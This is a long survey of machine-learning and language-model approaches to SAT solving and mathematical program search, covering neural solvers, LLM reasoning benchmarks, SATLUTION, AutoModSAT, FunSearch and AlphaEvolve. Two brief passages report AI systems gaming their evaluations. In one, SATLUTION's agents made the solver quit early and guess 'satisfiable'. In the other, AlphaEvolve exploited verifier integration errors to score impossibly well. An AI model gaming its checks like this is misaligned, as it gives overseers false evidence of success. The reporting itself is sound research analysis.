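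Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained NeuroSAT, the best-known early network, only to classify formulas as satisfiable or not (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018). It still learned to find solutions, and it solved formulas larger than any in its training data when it ran for more rounds. It was not competitive with conventional solvers.

Later networks often train without stored answers. For each clause, the program multiplies the probabilities that its parts are false to get the probability that the clause fails. If x, y and z are true with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the clause (x or not y or z) fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.04. Training reduces the sum of these probabilities over all clauses, which is the expected number of failed clauses. QuerySAT, the network in *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021), also evaluates a trial assignment in every round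 and uses the result to improve the next one.

### Graph networks against simple search

Skenderi and colleagues trained both networks on formulas with 16 to 256 variables, at ratios from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. At test time, they let the number of rounds grow to twice the number of variables. They compared the networks with two old, simple programs. Simulated annealing changes randomly chosen variables and gradually stops accepting changes that violate more clauses. Focused Metropolis search picks a violated clause at random and considers flipping one of its variables. On 3-SAT, it accepts a flip with probability 0.37 if it adds one violated clause and 0.14 if it adds two.

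The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that each program solved at up to 256 variables. It also shows the estimated highest ratio at which each program still succeeds on very large formulas, and the average time for a formula with 1,024 variables. Each cell gives the figure for 3-SAT and then for 4-SAT.

| Program | Solved (%) | Highest ratio, large formulas | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
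| NeuroSAT | 84.5 / 47.5 | 3.8 / at most about 8.1 | 14.6 / 24.9 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 / 66.6 | 4.1 / 9.1 | 134 / 323 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 / 82.6 | 4.1 / 9.5 | 1.8 / 13.0 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 / 95.2 | 4.2 / 9.8 | 1.8 / 3.8 |

On 3-SAT, QuerySAT matches simulated annealing's highest ratio but takes about 70 times as long. On 4-SAT, both networks do clearly worse than simulated annealing. The 4-SAT timings come from formulas with a ratio of 9.4, which is beyond what either network can handle at large sizes, so they mostly measure unsuccessful runs. The percentages may also overstate every program's performance, because a formula counted as satisfiable only if at least one program found a solution.

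Focused Metropolis search solves 4-SAT formulas with clause-to-variable ratios above 9.547, the point at which a few clusters hold most of the solutions. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) describes solving formulas beyond that point as almost impossible with existing algorithms. The benchmark results suggest that this is too pessimistic for 4-SAT, and that the networks fail at ratios well below any limit inherent in the problem.

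On small formulas, a program's success rate declines gradually as the ratio rises. As formulas get larger, the decline gets steeper, approaching a sudden drop at the program's highest ratio. A benchmark of very large 4-SAT formulas at a ratio of 9.3 would therefore show almost no progress from NeuroSAT to QuerySAT, even though the highest ratio rose from about 8.1 to 9.1. It would then show a jump to a success rate near 100% for simulated annealing.

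Networks newer than NeuroSAT and QuerySAT borrow more from conventional search. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) uses the same benchmark. One version of its network fixes some variables, then repairs the assignment by picking an unsatisfied clause at random and setting one of that clause's free variables to make the clause true.

### Language models on small formulas

A language model has to do the same search in text, writing down each choice and keeping track of which clauses it has satisfied. Hazra and colleagues tested language models on formulas with at most 10 variables, which have no more than 1,024 possible assignments. They presented many of the formulas as menu-planning problems, in which each diner wanted the menu to include at least one dish they liked or leave out at least one they disliked.

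Near the threshold, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 found correct answers only about 10 per cent of the time. They did better on formulas with many solutions, as would be expected if they were guessing. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas, and its accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. Its text resembled a conventional search with guesses, forced values and backtracking. Many of its errors were bookkeeping mistakes, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses. It also sometimes stopped before completing the search.

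The threshold is a less exact measure of difficulty for language models than for solvers, because formulas near it differ from easy ones in several ways at once. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compares two families of formulas that separate a conventional solver's workload from the ratio of clauses to variables. The models' accuracy differed by 1.7 percentage points between the families, well within chance, and which family had the higher accuracy varied by model. A dip in accuracy near a ratio of 4.27 therefore doesn't show that formulas there are hard for models and solvers for the same reason.

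Another problem is that a model can score well on yes/no questions without solving the formulas. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses 75-variable formulas with clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Nearly all formulas are satisfiable at the lowest ratio and nearly none are at the highest, so a model can score well at either extreme by always giving the same answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) warns that a tendency to answer "satisfiable" can produce deceptively high accuracy. Asking the model for a satisfying assignment and checking it removes this problem for satisfiable formulas.

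### Larger models, more attempts and longer reasoning

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of these three ways to use computation. In each of its 1,000 puzzles, the solver must work out who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on, and there is exactly one solution. A grid with N houses and M attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest grid to about $10^{17}$ for six houses and six attributes. A general version of the puzzle is NP-hard. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of possible arrangements.

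| System | Under $10^3$ | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^6$ to $10^{10}$ | Over $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 answers | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
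| o1, best of three runs | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

A fifty-fold increase in parameters doubled Llama's accuracy on the smallest puzzles but left it near zero on puzzles with more than a million possible arrangements. Longer reasoning helped far more. OpenAI's early reasoning models wrote about ten times as much text as GPT-4o, although they also differed from it in training. Accuracy dropped below one-half at roughly $10^3$ arrangements for GPT-4o and roughly $10^{10}$ for o1. The difference in grid size is smaller, from about 10 cells to about 25.

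Repeated attempts raised GPT-4o's coverage, the share of puzzles it solved at least once, but by less than they would have if the puzzles in each group were equally hard for it. If every puzzle in the group from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$ had the same 2.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, 128 attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 49 per cent, so many puzzles must have had a much lower chance. In the largest group, the same calculation gives 47 per cent, but the actual figure was 7 per cent. Benefiting from higher coverage also requires a way to pick out the correct answer. A short program could do this by checking each answer against the clues. Taking the most common answer instead raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 32 to 38 per cent.

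Lin and colleagues also compared the length of a model's reasoning with the number of contradictions that forced Z3, a conventional solver, to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per contradiction. Beyond about 30 contradictions, its reasoning stopped getting longer and its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity, but this result is for one model from 2024.

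Later models collapse at a higher difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models failed on SAT from the third difficulty level, while GPT-5 Pro solved every formula up to the sixth. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a collection of logic puzzles that includes many NP-hard types, reports that GPT-5.2's success rate was 81 times as high at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, so the lowest setting solved at most about 1.2 per cent of the puzzles. Both models date from 2025, so the strongest models of December 2026 can do at least this well.

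Even with these gains, the search still grows exponentially with formula size. A solver can work through a million contradictions in minutes, but a language model writing out the same search at 400 tokens per contradiction would need 400 million tokens. A model could write more concisely or find a shorter argument, but random formulas near the threshold offer few shortcuts.

### When the model can call a solver

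A language model with a code tool can write a formula to a file and run a SAT solver instead of searching in text. The solver would settle every formula in the tests with 10 or 75 variables almost instantly. Text-only results therefore measure how reliably a model carries out a long procedure on its own, and greatly understate what it can solve with ordinary software.

When a solver is available, the model's main task is translation. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025), a language model turns a puzzle into formal rules, and a solver searches for an arrangement that obeys them. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote rules that contained errors or contradicted one another, but did so much less often after further training. After this training, the size of a puzzle's grid mattered more than how difficult people found the puzzle, and some of the largest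 puzzles remained unsolved for lack of computing power.

A model that calls a solver is still bound by the solver's limits, unless it can simplify the formula first or improve the solver's code. For random 4-SAT with ratios between about 9.8 and 9.931, solutions almost always exist, but none of the programs that Skenderi and colleagues tested finds them reliably as formulas grow. Above the threshold, the task is to prove that no solution exists. Local search cannot do this, and conventional solvers take exponentially long to do it on random formulas. OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm does not guarantee any gain at practical sizes either. Dias and Lima confirmed this for random 3-SAT at the threshold in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026).

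## Language models that rewrite SAT solvers

A language model can call a SAT solver, but it can also try to improve the solver by rewriting its code. Human progress on the same task is unusually easy to measure because developers have competed almost every year since 2002, their solvers must now give checkable answers, and most of the old winning solvers still run.

### How a modern solver works

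Nearly all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then propagates, setting every other variable whose value now follows. A clause forces a value when all but one of its parts are false. The solver repeats these steps until it satisfies the formula or reaches a conflict, where every part of some clause is false.

Suppose a large formula contains the clauses (not p or not q or r), (not p or not r or t) and (not q or not t). The solver guesses that p is true, then s, then q. The first clause forces r to be true, the second forces t to be true, and the third fails because q and t are both true. The solver traces the conflict back through the forced values to p and q, and finds that s was not involved. It adds the clause (not p or not q), returns to the point just after it guessed p, and sets q to false. A solver that only backtracked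 would also set q to false, but it would not record the reason. If that branch failed too, it would set s to false, guess q again and run into the same contradiction.

If a conflict occurs with no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses then serve as a proof, which a separate program can check.

The solver occasionally restarts, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses. It tends to guess variables involved in recent conflicts. It also deletes learned clauses that seem useless, since they slow propagation. The heuristics for choosing variables, restarting and deleting clauses don't change the answer, but they can change the running time from seconds to days. These heuristics are the main part of the solver that language models rewrite.

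Solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables partly because propagation takes little computation. The solver watches only two parts of each clause and rechecks the clause only when one of them becomes false. The structure of these formulas also helps, because a short learned clause can rule out a large part of the search.

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran several solvers on 20 verification formulas averaging 11.7 million variables. MiniSat, a small solver from the 2000s, solved all of them in about 90 seconds each. Kissat, a far more advanced solver, solved only five of 20 formulas about register allocation within 5,000 seconds, although those formulas averaged just 381 variables.

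### Three decades of solvers on the same machines

Competition results from different years are not comparable, because the computers and the formulas change. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by running old and new solvers on one cluster, using formulas from six competitions. Armin Biere, the main developer of Kissat, and his colleagues wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches to get the old programs working. They were responding to a complaint that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. One of the people who made this complaint was João Marques-Silva, who had helped introduce clause learning in the 1990s with the solver GRASP.

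The table shows how many formulas some of these solvers solved, out of 400 from the 2022 competition and 300 from the 2011 competition.

| Solver | A notable feature | 2022 formulas | 2011 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, 1992 | Backtracking without clause learning | 14 | 19 |
| GRASP, 1997 | Clause learning | 7 | 35 |
| Chaff, 2001 | Cheap propagation, guesses guided by conflicts | 47 | 103 |
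| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | Simplifies the formula before searching | 148 | 156 |
| Glucose, 2011 | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep | 191 | 212 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | Simplifies the formula during the search | 205 | 203 |
| Maple-LCM, 2017 | Shortens learned clauses | 237 | 236 |
| Kissat, 2020 | Reuses values from promising partial solutions | 276 | 242 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | Adds random walks | 281 | 249 |

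Clause learning did not produce a jump when it first appeared in GRASP, which solved fewer formulas than the older Boehm solver on four of the five sets from 2011 to 2022. The big gains came with Chaff, which made propagation fast, and then with MiniSat. The 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 of the 2022 formulas, while BerkMin, one of the best solvers of 2003, solved 77. The counts for the oldest programs are rough because those programs were designed for smaller formulas and several crashed often.

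Progress since then has been slower and fairly steady. The 2011 winner solves 191 of the 2022 formulas and the 2022 winner solves 281, a gain of about eight a year. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all solve 237, and the 2020 winner solves 31 more than the 2019 winner. That jump partly reflects which solvers happened to win, because Biere's group already had a solver in 2019, CaDiCaL, that solves 266 of these formulas.

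How progress looks over time also depends on which formulas are used for testing. The winners from 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 each solved 80 of the 100 formulas from 2002, so progress seems to have levelled off, but on the newer set the same four programs solved between 245 and 284. Newer sets also favour newer solvers, because competitors supply many of the formulas. The 2025 SAT Competition asked each team for 20 new formulas, at least half of which had to take MiniSat more than a minute and be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour.

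### How SATLUTION edits a whole solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, September 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents edit a complete solver. The researchers, from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, took the idea from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs of up to a few hundred lines. A competitive SAT solver has tens of thousands of lines spread over hundreds of files.

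The agents started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition and a summary of how each had performed. In every cycle, a planning agent studied the code and the latest results and proposed changes, and a coding agent made them. Both agents were Claude models, and they had to record what they expected each change to do, what they had actually changed, and how it turned out.

Each new version then had to pass two sets of correctness checks. It first had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers. If it reported a solution, a program checked the solution by putting its values into the formula. If it reported that no solution existed, an independent checker checked its proof. A version that failed went back to the coding agent with a description of the error.

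The researchers ran each version that passed on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. With 800 processors, they could test two versions at a time in 5,000 seconds, the competition's time limit for a single formula. The agents then received the number of formulas solved, split by type and running time, along with memory use and a list of formulas that no earlier solver had solved.

From cycle 33 on, the agents also received the competition's official score, PAR-2, which is the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. Yu and colleagues had withheld it so that the agents would improve the solver rather than exploit the score. Until then, the feedback had mostly been the number of formulas solved, and the agents had concentrated on proving that formulas have no solution. Seeing PAR-2 led them to shift towards finding solutions faster.

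The agents worked under written rules. The researchers supplied the initial set, which included basic knowledge about SAT solving and banned shortcuts such as recognising particular formulas or predicting an answer without finding it. After each cycle, the system analysed what had gone wrong and added to the rules, for example by banning a kind of code that had caused a crash.

The starting rules made a large difference. In an early trial of 20 cycles without them, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some of the agents' changes made the solver end its search early and return a guess that the formula was satisfiable. Agents that relied only on rules they had written themselves also did worse.

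### The curve and the cost

The PAR-2 score on the 2024 formulas improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, as the agents combined the strengths of the five starting solvers. After that the gains got smaller. Around cycle 50 the evolved solver overtook the human-written solver that won the 2025 competition on these formulas, and by cycle 70 it was clearly ahead of every solver in the comparison.

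This looks like a smooth curve with diminishing returns, but some of the smoothness comes from how Yu and colleagues produced it. They describe the trend with a running average, which cannot change suddenly after dozens of cycles. They also dropped eleven versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the correctness checks and nine that were much slower than earlier versions. The later part of the curve is even harder to interpret, because by then the agents could see the score plotted on the vertical axis.

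The agents also had human help, although Yu and colleagues call the system autonomous. They write in the paper's discussion that the agents often struggled when left to run by themselves. People stepped in to deal with failed checks and memory errors, and in the later stages they chose the higher-level strategies and left the coding to the agents. They also built the correctness checks and the benchmarking system by hand. The curve therefore shows what a small team and its coding agents achieved together, and we cannot tell from it how much the agents contributed.

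The process took a matter of weeks, and the computing was cheap. The language models cost $1,938, and the 90,000 processor hours would have cost between $9,000 and $13,500 at cloud prices, for a total of at most about $15,500. This total excludes the researchers' time.

### The result on the 2025 formulas

Yu and colleagues then ran their best solvers on the 400 formulas from the 2025 competition, on which the agents had received no feedback. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the competition's human-designed winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up solved 331.

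SATLUTION did not take part in the competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two human entries officially solved 327 and 321 formulas, on different hardware and with less memory than in earlier years. The SATLUTION paper is right to use its own runs for both SATLUTION and the human entries, because comparing SATLUTION's 347 with the official 327 would inflate its lead from 13 to 20.

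The test was reasonably well separated from the training, but fewer than half of the 400 test formulas were new submissions. Codel and colleagues count 184 new ones, 116 older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 from an Anniversary track. SAT developers also tend to draw on the same kinds of problem every year, so the 2024 formulas used for tuning were probably similar to some in the test. The human entrants had the same advantage, because the 2024 formulas were public.

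Selection may also have biased the comparison. The three solvers are the best of several dozen versions, and if Yu and colleagues picked them by their 2025 results, luck would account for part of their lead. Luck probably wouldn't account for the whole lead, since even the third solver was ten formulas ahead of the human winner.

Thirteen formulas are about a fifth of the 66 that AE-Kissat-MAB left unsolved. They also matter a lot for the official ranking. In the competition, AE-Kissat-MAB had a PAR-2 score of 2,265 seconds, of which 1,825 came from the penalty for its 73 unsolved formulas.

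The SAT Museum allows a comparison with a year of human work. Between 2011 and 2022, each year's winner solved between three fewer and 31 more of the 2022 formulas than the previous year's winner. A gain of 13 would be the fourth largest of those eleven changes, which makes it a good year's progress. It also comes on top of a normal year's progress, because the 2025 entrants could also build on the 2024 solvers. The comparison is rough because the 2025 formulas are different and the best solvers could already solve most of them.

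SATLUTION inherited most of its ability from its five starting solvers. Several of them are versions of Kissat, and in July 2026 the competition gave Biere an award for open-source code that "formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners" (University of Freiburg, *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*). The agents changed or added about 12,800 lines of solver code. Many of their improvements extend ideas already in the starting solvers. One is a controller that tries several settings during a run and shifts towards those that work best on the current formula. Another is a program that detects symmetries so that the solver doesn't search equivalent cases repeatedly. Yu and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately because the changes were too entangled.

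Human winners build on earlier work just as much, and AE-Kissat-MAB is itself a version of Kissat. The comparison is therefore a fair test of improving existing solvers, but it gives no evidence that agents could have invented something like clause learning.

### AutoSAT and AutoModSAT

Two related systems used language models for a much narrower task. *AutoSAT*, published in 2026, uses a model to rewrite the heuristics of a simple solver called EasySAT and keeps the changes that help. With the settings of both competitors automatically tuned, the resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 groups of formulas but beat Kissat on only four. EasySAT lacks much of the engineering that has gone into Kissat over decades, so better heuristics could make up only part of the difference.

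Sun and colleagues built AutoModSAT, which starts from a stronger solver. They wrote that solver with seven of its heuristics in separate functions, each short enough for a language model to rewrite without breaking the rest. For each of 11 groups of formulas, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for new heuristics 50 times. One heuristic it produced was a restart rule. The solver restarts completely if recent conflicts are more than 20 per cent harder than the long-run average, and keeps part of its work if they are only slightly harder.

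AutoModSAT had the best PAR-2 score on eight of the 11 groups. The table shows the number of formulas solved in the groups where the solvers differed most, and in all 11 together. "Tuned" means that a conventional program adjusted the solver's settings for that group, also with 50 attempts.

| Formulas | Starting solver | Starting solver, tuned | Kissat, tuned | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
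| Register allocation (20) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Knight's tours (56) | 7 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Zamkeller puzzles (80) | 54 | 62 | 75 | 66 |
| All 11 groups (435) | 312 | 332 | 347 | 355 |

Rewriting the solver's code helped more than tuning its settings, so the model found improvements that were not available through the settings. But AutoModSAT's overall lead over tuned Kissat depends on one group of formulas, register allocation. Without that group, AutoModSAT solved 337 formulas and tuned Kissat solved 339.

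On register allocation, the number of formulas solved jumped from five to 18. This took 50 requests to a model that was not among the strongest even in 2025, and no other group improved nearly as much. A heuristic that suits one type of formula can make nearly the whole group solvable at once, but averaging over a mixed set like the competition's hides such jumps.

AutoModSAT also had an easier task than SATLUTION, because it could produce a different solver for each group of formulas. Sun and colleagues describe the final test as having a longer time limit than the search for heuristics, but not a new kind of formula. Solvers tailored this way are useful to a company that solves similar formulas every day, but their results are weaker evidence of a better general solver.

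### AI-written solvers in the 2026 competition

According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, every track in the 2026 competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with their own awards, and these solvers could not win the regular prizes. The regular rankings therefore don't show whether an AI-tuned solver would have come first.

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, lists the regular winners. In the main track, a version of Kissat with a symmetry-breaking program solved 276 formulas on one processor core, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Mallob solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. The main-track figure for 2025 was 327, but the formulas were different, so the drop to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse.

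If the three tracks used the same formulas, extra hardware helped little. Mallob had up to 6.4 times the main track's computing time on 32 cores and up to 32 times on 800 cores, but it gained only 24 and 25 formulas. Parallel solvers duplicate some of their work, and the shorter time limits reduced the larger machine's gain. Even so, SATLUTION's gain of 13 formulas on a single core compares well with what a developer could expect from buying more processors.

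An AI-tuned solver from a team at Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology took first place for satisfiable formulas in the parallel AI category, according to *LLM For Algorithm Design* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart). The team's system, like SATLUTION, used several agents to edit a whole code base and tested the results on a large cluster. According to the article, AI-tuned solvers had to outperform the best conventional solver to receive an award, which would make this one the strongest parallel entry on satisfiable formulas. But the article gives no scores, and the competition's page on its tracks doesn't list such a condition for the AI categories.

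## Program search for mathematical constructions: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

SATLUTION scaled up LLM-guided program search, which researchers first tried on programs of a few lines. A language model rewrites programs, a verifier scores what they produce, and the best programs go back to the model for another round. A search for a mathematical construction usually needs to find only one good object, such as a large set of points or a tight packing of circles, while a SAT solver has to handle hundreds of different formulas.

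### How FunSearch works

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used Google DeepMind's system FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines wrap around at the edges, so three points form a line when each coordinate is either the same in all three or different in all three. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (2,2) is on a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

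The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It starts with an empty set, takes the points in order of priority, and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the priority function, which gives each point a number. The search begins with a function that gives every point the same number.

In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, as versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of version 2. The language model writes the rest of version 2, and FunSearch uses this new function to build a set. If the code crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid set, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise, the size of the set becomes the function's score, and FunSearch adds the function to the database.

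FunSearch divides its database into several populations called islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, so each island evolves separately. Without this separation, variants of an early success could fill the whole database and leave the search stuck. Periodically, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best functions from a surviving island.

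The search improves the examples in the language model's prompts without changing the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a fast model, rather than a slower and better one, and needed about a million samples to get their results.

### Why search over programs

In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about $10^{779}$. An ordinary local search would add, remove or swap points one at a time, whereas changing one line of a priority function can rearrange the whole set at once.

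*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to search for programs. Many of the best mathematical objects are regular enough for a short program to describe, while the many mediocre objects where a local search can get stuck mostly are not. Several different programs may also produce the same good object, which makes it easier to find. However, calling a language model takes so much more computation than swapping a point that program search may test thousands or millions of times fewer candidates.

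FunSearch's results support the idea that programs tend to produce regular objects. One of its targets was a full admissible set, which specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Three of five runs found one, and all three sets had a symmetry that fewer than 1 per cent of such sets have.

The results also depend on the language model, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Codey found a larger admissible set, with 3,003 vectors, in two of five runs. StarCoder, an open model, came close but never found one. Random edits to the code without a language model were still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs.

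### The cap set of size 512

Taking every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 gives a cap set of 256 points in eight dimensions. Combining the largest cap sets in six and two dimensions, which have 112 and 4 points, gives 448. The record before FunSearch was 496, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points.

Only four of its 140 runs did so. At that rate, five runs would have a 13 per cent chance of producing the result, and a 90 per cent chance would take about 80 runs. An experiment with two million programs costs an estimated $800 to $1,400, according to the supplement, so 80 runs of that size would cost at least $64,000.

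*X-evolve* later matched FunSearch's record of 512 but did not beat it. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that newer language models may have seen FunSearch's program in their training data, so matching the record is weaker evidence than setting it. Nobody knows whether a larger set exists, because mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

FunSearch also raised the lower bound on the capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of $c_n^{1/n}$ over all n. The 512-point set gives a lower bound of 2.181, but admissible sets give higher bounds. FunSearch's first admissible set raised the record from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and saw that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike.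 They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Most of the gain came after the researchers had understood the program and narrowed the search. *X-evolve* has since reached 2.2203. The best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756.

A conventional solver did much worse than FunSearch on admissible sets. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours, with ten variables fixed differently in each copy. Without handwritten hints, the solver reached only the smallest of five targets. FunSearch reached four, and all five once it used the symmetry.

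### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which SATLUTION was modeled on, followed in May 2025. It edits whole files instead of one short function, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Besides mathematical constructions, it found a more efficient way to multiply small matrices and ways to reduce Google's own computing use. It also found structures that Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used in *AI as a research partner* to strengthen results on approximation.

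Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolving programs are themselves search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One compute-heavy call to the language model can thus lead to millions of quick tests. Early programs tend to search broadly and later ones make fine adjustments, so the final object may come from a sequence of programs that is hard to interpret. When the researchers wanted a general pattern, they asked for a program that works for every problem size and scored it on many sizes.

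AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems, improved on several and fell short on others. Its success could also vary within a problem. When spreading points as far apart as possible on a sphere, it matched the optimum for 12 points but fell 0.07 per cent short of the record for 200.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for difference bases. A difference basis is a ruler whose marks measure every whole distance from 1 to n, with repeats allowed. Its score is the number of marks squared, divided by n, and lower is better. The ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 scores 16/6, or 2.667. The previous record, 2.6571, was only slightly better and came from a ruler with 128 marks that measures every distance up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction. It then reached 2.6390, which closed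 about 8 per cent of the gap between the previous record and the proven lower limit of 2.4345.

AlphaEvolve matched a known construction for Turán's tetrahedron problem, which asks for as many triples of points as possible without choosing all four triples from any set of four points. The construction splits the points into three equal groups, arranged in a circle. It takes every triple with one point from each group, and every triple with two points from one group and one from the next. For large numbers of points, these make up 5/9 (about 0.5556) of all triples. AlphaEvolve usually found this construction within one round and then found nothing better. Mathematicians conjecture that 5/9 is the maximum, and the best upper bound in the study is 0.5617, so the search may have stopped improving because no better construction exists.

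AlphaEvolve failed on a problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The aim is to find a function for which the area under the product of the function and its shifted copy stays large for every shift from 0 to 1. The score is the smallest of these areas divided by the square of the area under the function, and the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve proposed very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the verifier's numerical integration. This was the first problem the researchers tried, before they had thought of search mode, and they expect that search mode with simpler functions would have worked better.

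### More computation and stronger models

For their tests of scaling, Georgiev and colleagues used a problem that is quick to score, the first autocorrelation inequality. The program has to find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself has a low peak for the function's area. *EvoDuet* (2026) gives the formula for a step function with n equal-width steps of heights $h_1, \dots, h_n$:

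$$C_1 = \frac{2n\,\max_k (h*h)_k}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2}$$

A function with two steps of equal height scores 2. With heights 1 and 2, the convolution is (1, 4, 4), and the score falls to 4 × 4 / 9, or 1.78. Mathematicians once conjectured that the minimum was 1.571, but by 2025 they had found more complicated functions that score about 1.51.

The researchers ran AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads and averaged the results over 10 to 100 runs for each setting. With 20 threads, it beat the published record much sooner than with 2, but it cost more money because it made more calls to the language model in total.

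They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if its calls were of similar length, it was still 7 to 15 times cheaper. It beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. The expensive model did better on harder problems. One example was finding Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point of a finite space, a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions of these sets. Mixing models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, possibly because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

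FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) also reports no visible benefit from larger models in occasional FunSearch runs on a newer problem. A better model may have little advantage when writing a function of ten or twenty lines.

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of computation more systematically. They ran small open models on three geometric problems, with up to 512 calls per run and ten runs per setting, and scored results as fractions of the best published value. When they split the calls well between successive rounds and parallel attempts, the average score rose smoothly with computation. Larger models scored higher for the same number of calls, but much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the computation used in each call. On one problem,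 the curves for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided.

Their fitted formula for the remaining gap 1 − V, with T rounds of N attempts each, resembles an ordinary scaling law:

$$1 - V = K\,T^{a}\,N^{\,b + c\ln T}$$

The researchers fitted the constants K, a, b and c separately for each model and problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model on circle packing, a is −0.602, so with one attempt per round, doubling the number of rounds cuts the gap by about a third.

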